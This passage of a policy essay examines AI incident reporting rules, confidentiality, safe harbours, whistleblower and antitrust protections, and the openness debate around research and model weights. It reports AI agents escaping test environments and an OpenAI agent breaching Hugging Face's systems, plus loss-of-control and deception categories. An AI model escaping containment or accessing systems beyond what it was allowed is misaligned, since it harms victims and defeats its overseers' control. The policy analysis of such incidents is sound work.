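
### How low to set the threshold

A high reporting threshold means less work for everyone, but it can mean that the government learns of a danger only after people have died. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law that covers only deaths and massive damage adds little to what governments and the public would already know. They would have the law also cover the theft of a model, the loss of control over one even without harm, and unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or safety failures.

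The present wording also assumes that the model is the problem. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) blames the recent failures on faulty test environments, which companies could have prevented by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. If this is right, the deception category targets the wrong problem. A company could repeatedly let agents out through careless testing and never have to report it, because none of the agents deceived the company. The federal definition of a control incident would cover these cases whichever explanation is correct.

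A low threshold could produce many reports. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of questionable behaviour. If developers had to report 30,000 of them and an official spent an hour reading each, the work would occupy about 17 full-time staff for a year, which a national government could easily afford. NASA already receives about 12,000 aviation reports a month.

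The burden on companies could be much higher. If engineers and lawyers spent ten hours on each report, the same 30,000 reports would occupy about 167 people for a year. Most of the reports would probably concern minor events, and officials might miss the few that mattered. Companies might also stop looking for problems if each one they found meant ten hours of paperwork.

The choice is easier if different events need different reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that light requirements can cover a wide range of events and heavier ones a narrower range. A company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice and provide the details later. For less serious events, it could send periodic reports that combine events and omit names. If the 30,000 episodes were reported as monthly counts by type and severity, with full reports on the worst 300, writing time would fall from 300,000 hours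 to 3,000, plus the time to sort and count the rest.

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that rules for reporting cyber incidents should follow from the policy purposes they serve, and the same reasoning applies to AI incidents. A government that wants to stop an attack in progress needs a few facts within hours. To learn why AI agents escape from tests, it needs detailed accounts of near misses, but it can wait weeks for them. The report that SB 53 requires within 15 days comes too late for an emergency and has too little detail for an investigation, though the law's separate 24-hour rule covers the most urgent cases.

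Regulators can narrow a broad reporting duty later. Hoefer expects that a large collection of reports would show which failures recur and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. Regulators could then drop the categories that turned out not to matter. A threshold that is too high is much harder to correct, because the evidence for lowering it would be in the reports that developers never had to file.

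There are no official figures yet on how many critical safety incidents developers have reported. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. That report will contain only anonymised, combined information about the incidents the office has reviewed. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence that the models were safe, since the count would not have included the Hugging Face breach.

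## Confidentiality, liability and antitrust protection for companies that report

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts to show what the company knew and when. For example, OpenAI admitted that its staff let a test continue after an alert in June, before the Hugging Face breach. Other developers can learn from that admission, but a lawyer for Hugging Face could also quote it in court.

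A government can encourage candid reports by reducing the risks of reporting. It can keep the reports confidential, treat companies more leniently when they report their own failures, or let competitors share information about incidents without risking an antitrust suit. Each of these protections usually leaves the public knowing less or less able to hold a company to account.

### Who can read a report

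California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, along with employees' reports and developers' summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The state otherwise releases only an anonymized annual summary to the public.

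The EU's AI Act requires officials to keep the incident information they receive, including trade secrets, confidential. US federal law has no disclosure exemption specifically for AI incident reports, but the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information. The 1992 ruling on nuclear inspectors' reports relied on that exemption. The exemption probably protects much of what an AI company would send voluntarily, though the company could not be sure until somebody sued for the report.

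Keeping a report from the public still leaves open who inside government can read it. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement*, an older cybersecurity proposal, called on Congress to make companies report significant breaches "without fear of punishment". Officials would anonymise the reports and share them widely within the government in real time, which would help agencies defend themselves quickly. But each additional agency that receives a report might open an investigation, and removing the company's name offers little protection when only a handful of companies could have written the report.

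The case for public scrutiny is strong. OpenAI gave more detail about the Hugging Face breach after security researchers and executives pressed it to, which they could do only because they knew about the breach. Confidential reporting also hides how well the regulator does its job. A secret archive of AI incidents could conceal neglect like the FAA's before TWA Flight 514 crashed.

Companies can also benefit from publication. McGregor, of the AI Incident Database, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake detection company, said in the same article that when a company hides a breach, the attackers may be the only outsiders who know about it.

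Confidentiality can be temporary and partial. A regulator could withhold technical details until developers had fixed the weakness, then publish a summary of the incident. It could reasonably name the company if its system harmed an outsider. Near misses could stay anonymous, since nobody outside is owed an explanation and these are the incidents a company can most easily keep to itself.

### How US policy moved from threats to leniency

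In early October 2026, the White House relied mainly on threats. After Anthropic disclosed the stray visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that late notice, inadequate fixes and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

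The White House wanted lawsuits under existing law to keep AI safe, but experts doubted that US law covered rogue agents, wrote Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found no clear answer. One law that might apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A developer whose agent escaped a test can argue that it did not intend the intrusion. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflicts over who would pay.

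Legal uncertainty can still frighten companies. By late October, Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* was describing a "whirlwind" of policy and regulation, with so many lawsuits and investigations that they were hard to track.

On 12 November the task force met again and took a softer line. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that members discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cited an unnamed official who said the task force had advised agencies that their usual standards for acting against a company after a cyber incident might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information. The official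 said the task force also urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

The Chinese article is only partly right to call this a reversal. The October warning was for developers whose own models had misbehaved. The article presents the November advice as an incentive for AI developers, but Reuters describes it as help for critical infrastructure. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, likewise refers to companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and limits the leniency to voluntary reports made in good faith. That version would naturally benefit a victim such as Hugging Face, but it might not help OpenAI, whose agents did the hacking.

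In December the advice became a presidential memo. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that the memo would ease liability for companies that report voluntarily. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), citing Bloomberg, added that it covers incidents that companies are not legally required to disclose. These could include an agent's escape from a test. The company would still have to clean up after the incident and prevent a repeat. Agencies have 12 months to work out the details, so a company that finds an incident now cannot know how much protection it will get.

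The memo's protection is also limited because a federal regulator can reduce its own penalties but can't stop Hugging Face or a state attorney general from suing. McGregor blamed private lawsuits for companies' silence, so the new policy leaves perhaps the largest deterrent to reporting in place.

Congress went further in 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about digital threats in the approved way. The law lapsed for a time in 2025, and its latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reported that 35 industry groups had asked Congress to extend it. Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, warned that the government already worries it knows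 too little about growing threats, and that the problem could worsen if the law expires. Even if Congress renews it, the law fits AI incidents poorly because it protects descriptions of threats and defences, which may not include an account of why a company's own agent misbehaved.

### What a safe harbour should excuse

A safe harbour is a legal promise to penalise a company less, or not at all, for what it reports in good faith. Some people doubt that companies need one. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that good reporting lowers the risk of litigation. A company in court must show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents and fixing them is evidence that it did. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, thought reporting might invite lawsuits.

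Both can be right about different companies. Jeanmarie's argument works for a developer that spotted a problem and fixed it, but not so well for one that saw an alert and carried on, and others could learn most from that second kind of report.

The opposite danger is that a safe harbour excuses negligence. If reporting an incident removes the penalty, a company can save money on containment, let its agents escape and then file a report. How serious this danger is depends on how much reporting reduces the penalty. Suppose a careless company faces a fine of $10 million for an incident, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out if the company says nothing. Silence then costs the company $2 million on average.

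| Policy | Fine if it reports | Average fine if it stays silent | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | $10 million | $2 million | Stay silent |
| Full immunity | Nothing | $2 million | Report |
| Partial discount | $1.9 million | $2 million | Report |

With full immunity, the company reports the incident but pays no fine for its carelessness. With the partial discount, it also reports, and it still expects to pay almost as much as it would have if it had hidden the incident. In general, a company that cares only about fines will report if the reduced fine is lower than the full fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. If the full fine were $10 million and audits or whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 60%, the regulator could set the reduced fine at just under $6 million and the company would still report.

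Real companies also worry about lawsuits and bad publicity, so the discount might have to be larger. A company that must pay $1.9 million for each incident it finds also has a reason not to search its records, a problem that matters more after the incidents of 2026. A regulator could waive the fine for incidents found in a systematic search, or it could require the search.

Some conditions would make a safe harbour harder to abuse:

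- The company reports within a few days of discovering the incident, and before a journalist or victim exposes it.
- It tells the people and organisations affected at about the same time.
- It preserves its logs and lets investigators see them.
- It fixes the cause, and gets no protection if the same failure happens again.
- It did not cause the incident deliberately or recklessly, and did not hide it.
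- Victims can still claim compensation.

Under a three-day limit, Anthropic would have failed the first condition over the visa applications, because it took at least eight days to tell the State Department. OpenAI would have done better on timing, since it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A regulator would still have to decide whether letting the test continue after the June alert was reckless or just a mistake. No wording of the conditions can avoid that judgement, and an agency that always gives companies the benefit of the doubt will end up excusing negligence.

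Congress has also tried protecting a company's report without protecting the underlying facts. Under a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies, courts may not admit as evidence a company's report or the documents it created solely to prepare that report. Claimants can still demand the company's other records. A similar rule for AI would let an engineer explain an incident frankly to the government without giving opposing lawyers evidence to use in court. The court would lose the clearest account of what happened, and a poor claimant might struggle to reconstruct it from thousands of pages of logs. That would be a smaller loss than having no report at all, provided that the company had to keep the logs.

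### Antitrust and talks between competitors

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and people harmed by one can sue for three times their losses. Courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. Lawyers therefore tend to worry when rival companies meet, even to discuss safety.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. A developer can warn another about a jailbreak while both remain free to decide what to sell and when. If they agree to delay their next models until they have solved a safety problem, they are restricting supply, even if their reasons are good. Sharing incident information is usually closer to the first case, but a full account may reveal what an unreleased model can do and roughly when it will be ready.

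The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement carries relatively little antitrust risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers only risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Members can share information about these risks without discussing prices or customers. Dangerous capabilities are the most sensitive subject, because a capability that worries a safety team may also be a selling point. Little is public about how the agreement is used, so outsiders cannot tell whether legal caution keeps members from sharing much.

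A lawsuit in September 2026 gave companies more reason for caution. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reported that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit doesn't challenge the sharing of incident reports, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to say less to its rivals in general.

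Most of the antitrust experts questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies might use an exemption to hold back a cheaper product, or to agree that none of them would publish an embarrassing finding, and customers could not challenge them. Guidance can instead list what companies may safely share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission did this for cyber threats in 2014, when they stated that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

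But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September suit. For cyber threats, Congress dealt with this by including a limited antitrust exemption in the 2015 law, but the exemption will end if the law expires. An equally narrow exemption for AI incidents, covering causes and fixes but not release dates or pauses, seems a reasonable compromise. In the meantime, companies can avoid most of the problem by reporting to a government body and letting it pass on the warning, as airline staff do through NASA.

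### When employees speak and the company does not

Protections for companies that report do not reveal incidents that a company has decided to keep quiet about, and its employees may be the only other people who know. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who have reasonable grounds to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

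The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and many engineers. It does not cover leaks to the press. It would also have done little for someone who noticed Anthropic's stray visa applications, because they posed no catastrophic risk. However, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected breaches of other laws.

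The EU protects more people. Its Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through a secure channel. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger is imminent. But the person must be reporting a breach, and an alarming near miss may not be a breach.

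The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending in the US Congress, would cover employees and contractors across the industry. It would protect those who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law was broken, or security lapses that could let someone steal an AI system. SB 53 does not count a theft as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, so the federal bill would let staff report much earlier. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court.

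The main cause of delay in most of the 2026 cases was that nobody in the company had noticed the problem, so whistleblowers had nothing to report. Before the Hugging Face breach, however, OpenAI staff saw warning signs for weeks. Better whistleblower protection might have led one of them to contact a regulator before the attack, but only if that person had thought the signs serious enough to risk their career.

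### Why the recipient matters

A promise of confidentiality or leniency is only as reliable as the body that makes it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke, reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department and a likely recipient of AI companies' secrets. The request raised concerns about CAISSI's independence.

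CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA) test AI models before release under a voluntary scheme. The NSA also receives voluntary incident reports, as does NIST, which, like CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department. A company might worry that a candid report to any of them would reach political staff who could use it to reward friends or punish critics. The public might worry that the White House would play down a dangerous result from a company it favoured. An informal reporting line makes both suspicions harder to dispel because it leaves no clear record of who asked for what.

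The task force's own reporting channel has a similar weakness. The task force's leaders include Emil Michael, who is building the channel, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. 金融界 reports that the commission signalled in the autumn that it might take legal action against AI companies over product safety. A developer that reports to the task force may therefore be giving information to the head of an agency that could sue it.

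Congress could make companies more willing to report incidents by sending the reports to a body with no power to punish, and by specifying in law who else may see them and for what purpose. These protections should be in law because a company deciding whether to report an incident in 2026 has to consider who will have access to the report in 2029. An administration can withdraw a memo at any time, and this one changed its tone within about a month.

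## Which parts of AI research benefit from being open

Other developers mostly use an incident report to avoid repeating the failure it describes, but research has more varied uses. A new training method can make every developer's models more capable, a containment method can make them safer, and a single paper may contain both. The case for open research therefore depends on what a company would publish.

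The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), knew of no earlier academic paper on this question. He treats openness as several separate choices, because a company can publish its code but hide its plans. He judges the long-term effects of openness by how it would affect the "control problem" of making very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the "political problem" of getting the people who control such AI to use it for the common good.

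### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Bostrom expects the short-term benefits of publishing source code and science to outweigh the harms. Publication lets more people use existing techniques at little extra cost. Over a longer period, the effects depend largely on who decides to publish. If one company chooses to publish, researchers elsewhere waste less effort on duplicate work, and AI probably advances a little faster. If a law requires every company to publish, they may invest less in research because competitors can copy the results.

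Companies would still have some reasons to invest in research if they had to publish it. Doing research helps their staff understand other people's discoveries, copying takes time, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom can't say whether a general rule requiring publication would speed up progress or slow it down, so a government has reason to encourage scientific publication before it considers requiring it.

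He regards data as similar to code, but with added privacy problems, and thinks many data sets are useful for only one application. That view is outdated, because the text used to train a general-purpose model is useful for almost every application. Companies now guard this text closely.

Openness about safety techniques is the easiest to justify. Bostrom calls it "unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much about other things. Developers should share what they know about risks and methods of control, and let outside researchers help.

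Openness about capabilities means telling people what an AI system can do and what its developer expects it to do soon. Governments and the public can then prepare, and funders can put more money into safety when the danger is close. But rivals also learn how near they are to the leader. Bostrom cites a mathematical model in which this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, even if it helps nobody build a better system. A developer that discovers it is only slightly behind has a reason to cut corners on safety.

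He generally welcomes openness about goals, plans and governance. A company that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to rush, and one that publishes its goals is easier to trust.

### How a shrinking lead affects safety

Bostrom's main worry is that openness could leave the leader too little time for safety work in the last stage of a race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader is probably less far ahead. Some safety work may depend on the details of the finished system and have to wait until the rest is complete. If that work took six months, as Bostrom imagines, a leader less than six months ahead would lose first place by doing it, perhaps to a less careful developer.

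Suppose that the leader is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, and that open research would cut this to three. The lead that remains after the safety work is

L − a + b,

where L is the original lead, a is the time the leader spends on the work, and b is the time the rival spends on it.

| Situation | L | a | b | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed research, careless rival | 12 months | 6 | 0 | 6 months |
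| Open research, careless rival | 3 months | 6 | 0 | 3 months behind |
| Open research, with better safety methods that others have published | 3 months | 2 | 0 | 1 month |
| Open research, and both developers do the work | 3 months | 6 | 6 | 3 months |

Openness about science and code reduces L. Openness about safety methods reduces a and may also raise b, because a rival is more likely to take a precaution that others have already worked out. The last row is the most relevant to governments. A rule that made both developers do the safety work would protect even a narrow lead, but a national rule reaches only some developers.

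More rivals make it more likely that at least one skips the safety work. If each has a 10% chance of skipping it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one rival and 65% with ten. Bostrom adds that safety measures could make an AI system slower or less capable. A developer with a long lead might, for a while, tolerate a system that ran a hundred times slower, but a developer with a short lead could not.

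If the critical stage is far off, anything a company publishes now will have spread by then anyway, so the company could publish freely at first and stop later. However, Bostrom points out that if a company can stop publishing, its openness is not a convincing promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. A company can also usually publish a secret later, but can't take back what it has published.

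### Problems with the argument

A long lead gives a company time for safety work but doesn't make it do that work. Bostrom's argument depends on at least some leading companies using the time well. In July 2026, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that one of its internal systems had been compromised. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much competition influenced that decision, but a company with a comfortable lead might have done the same.

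The line between safety and capability research is also unclear. Researchers developed training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made them much more useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model without this training that was more than 100 times its size.

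Sharing safety research can do more harm than good if it also helps a rival catch up. Suppose the leading developer is seven months ahead and its safety work takes six, which leaves one month to spare. If the developers pool their safety research, the work might take only five months, but the rival might also learn enough to close the gap by two months, leaving the leader no time to spare. Sharing a safety method is more likely to help when the method does little to improve performance, as with a way of recording what agents do or a test for deception.

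Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, since a model that can't do a task fails visibly. Outside researchers may also care more about safety because they don't profit from the product. These are reasons to give them access to the model, which a company can do without publishing its training methods.

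Another argument for openness is that it spreads power. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to Bostrom, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified and noted that people who work on AI safety disagreed about openness.

Bostrom's paper includes a simple model of how openness affects power, in which building advanced AI takes three key ideas. A lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea, and a team of ten has a 65% chance. If nobody publishes, the team has a 28% chance of finding all three and the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance. If two ideas are already public, the team's chance of having all three rises to 65% and the lone researcher's to 10%. The team is then 6.5 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, down from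 about 276 times.

Openness would greatly help small groups if they lacked only ideas, but if the main obstacle is computing power, it favours those who can afford the most of it, mainly large companies and governments. Bostrom also doubts that having many AI systems would make the world safer. Systems built from the same public code could share a flaw, and they might not keep one another in check.

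Secrecy may not last long enough to matter much, because staff change employers and rivals work towards the same ideas. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If safety work takes six months, a developer with a four-month lead over open models would finish it two months after they caught up, and one with a seven-month lead would finish a month before. The nearest closed competitor may be closer than that. Publication does less damage to a lead that is already short, but six months of safety work would then need an agreement or a rule to protect it.

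### The case for open weights

Bostrom did not discuss model weights separately. In some ways, publishing them narrows the gap more than publishing code does, because someone who downloads a model does not have to pay for training it. The developer also loses control of the model, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The developer can't withdraw a dangerous model from people who have already downloaded it, and Hedlin notes that users can often remove the safeguards easily.

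Supporters of open-weight models see the developer's loss of control as part of the benefit. Researchers can look inside the models, businesses can adapt them, and no company can withdraw access. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse an attack on its systems. In a statement quoted by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described overwhelming benefits for "progress, safety, economic development, and cultural diversity". He thought closed systems controlling what people read and see were a greater near-term danger than misuse of open ones.

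Industry groups put more emphasis on cost and national advantage. In July 2026, 25 technology companies argued in an open letter that American leadership in AI depends on an open model ecosystem (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*). In December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it said lower the cost of AI across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). These groups have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and software companies want cheap models to build on. They may still be right about costs, but lower prices are not evidence about safety.

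*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2025) argues for assessing the components of an AI system separately instead of labelling the whole system "open" or "closed". It accepts that openness invites independent oversight, but warns that large technology companies can use it to entrench their power and that adversaries can use it to save years of work. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* describes a similar approach, in which data, code, weights and documentation are considered separately to establish who can inspect, use and build on a system at each layer. A government that adopted this approach could promote the release of safety tests and documentation for every model, and judge each release of weights by what the model can do.

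### US policy on open weights

In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on powerful models with public weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, evaluate the evidence and prepare to act if necessary.

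The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models more strongly. It argued that they had strategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, and that the government should create a supportive environment for them. It proposed helping start-ups and academics get computing power. Developers would still decide whether to release their weights.

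In June 2026 President Trump signed an order letting the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed companies a framework for this voluntary review, which covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models were exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework.

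A review before release is most valuable for an open model, because a company that finds a problem afterwards can't recall the model, whereas it could still restrict a closed one. The exemption is easy to defend while American open models are well behind the frontier, and Xinhua added that the government might review them later if their abilities jumped. But if the White House waits for a breakthrough to become public, the company may have already released the weights.

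The US government has also not made support for open models a formal priority. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly because most of the capable ones are now Chinese. He accepts that people will use open models whatever the US does, so the government can mainly influence how safe the available ones are.

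### From open publication to selective release

When Bostrom wrote his paper, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, sometimes with code. OpenAI had put openness in its name, but in March 2023 it withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety.

Other companies also became more selective about what they published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The 2025 transparency index found signs of growing secrecy.

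American frontier developers now generally publish smaller models, test results and some safety work, but keep the methods behind their strongest models secret. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019 but kept the weights of its best models private. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have continued to publish the weights of highly capable systems.

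Selective release fits Bostrom's advice in one respect, since he worried most about science and code. But the companies choose what to release based on what helps them commercially, which is not always what would help safety. In the 2025 index, companies published capability tests far more often than risk tests, the opposite of what Bostrom would probably have preferred.

Companies have also begun to publish results from models that outsiders cannot use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, using an internal version of its next major model, Astra. It estimated that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for another model, and it supplied proofs that a computer could check. Outsiders gained access in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI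 is changing math* (2026).

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

On 6 October, OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from another internal model. It did not release the model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company had started training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published group of results.

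A week earlier, AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted, had recommended how companies should release such work. The table compares the group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) with OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Continued the tests |
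| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries |
| Publish the time taken and the estimated cost | Published estimates, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing |
| Explain how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it attempted |
| Use an archive that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
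| Supply computer-checkable proofs where possible | Supplied them for many results |
| Fund the work of understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI followed much of the advice about publication but rejected the advice about access. It argued that testing internal models helps it develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working to release this model responsibly. AGMAI warned of a "two-tier system" in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that some mathematicians doubted they could build on the findings without the model. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) called the release of the papers "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

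Outsiders still learned a great deal from the papers. Mathematicians can use a correct theorem without knowing how anyone found it. Governments learned what an unreleased model could do within six weeks of the start of its training, and so did rivals. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI was open about the model's capabilities but not about the science and code behind them. Competitors can then see how far behind they are without getting the means to catch up, which may add to the pressure to hurry.

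Errors should also be easier to find because the work is public. OpenAI warned that some results without a computer-checkable proof could have problems. According to Constantin, it promised to fix any problems quickly and keep every earlier version public.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of partial openness, because a computer can check a formal proof without access to the model that wrote it. But to assess a company's claim that its model will stay inside a test environment, outsiders have to test the model, examine its records, or rely on someone who has done so.

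## When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Few people could use OpenAI's mathematics papers to hurt anyone. A paper on how to break into a common type of server is more dangerous, because criminals can read it as easily as the people who run the servers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more from such a publication, but it covers only the effect on deliberate misuse. Publishing research has other benefits, such as economic growth, so a government could still reasonably favour a publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

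### What decides which side gains

Publication does little extra harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves anyway or learned it from one another. It also does little good if defenders already knew it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related argument that a paper is harmless because another team will soon publish the same thing. Every team could say that, so they want researchers to ask what the whole field should decide.

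How much disclosure helps each side also depends on whether that side can use the knowledge. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Who falls in the zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had come close to discovering it themselves, while code helps people with less skill. Model weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Researchers can therefore sometimes make a published result harder to misuse by leaving out the code.

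Defenders gain from disclosure only if they can act on it. A centrifuge design helps a country make fuel for a nuclear bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Even when a fix exists, it may spread slowly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though people in his own field, computer security, routinely publish flaws.

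### Why software is a misleading guide

Computer security researchers have good reasons to publish the flaws they find. A software company can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Publication therefore tends to help defenders, at least once the company has had time to write the patch.

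Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers had borrowed computer security's reasoning about disclosure without checking whether it fitted AI. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 text model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also compared the release to practice in that field. One of two master's students at Brown University who published their own copy of GPT-2 objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when software researchers often waited about one month.

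But many misuses of AI exploit people's habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit they would not want to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

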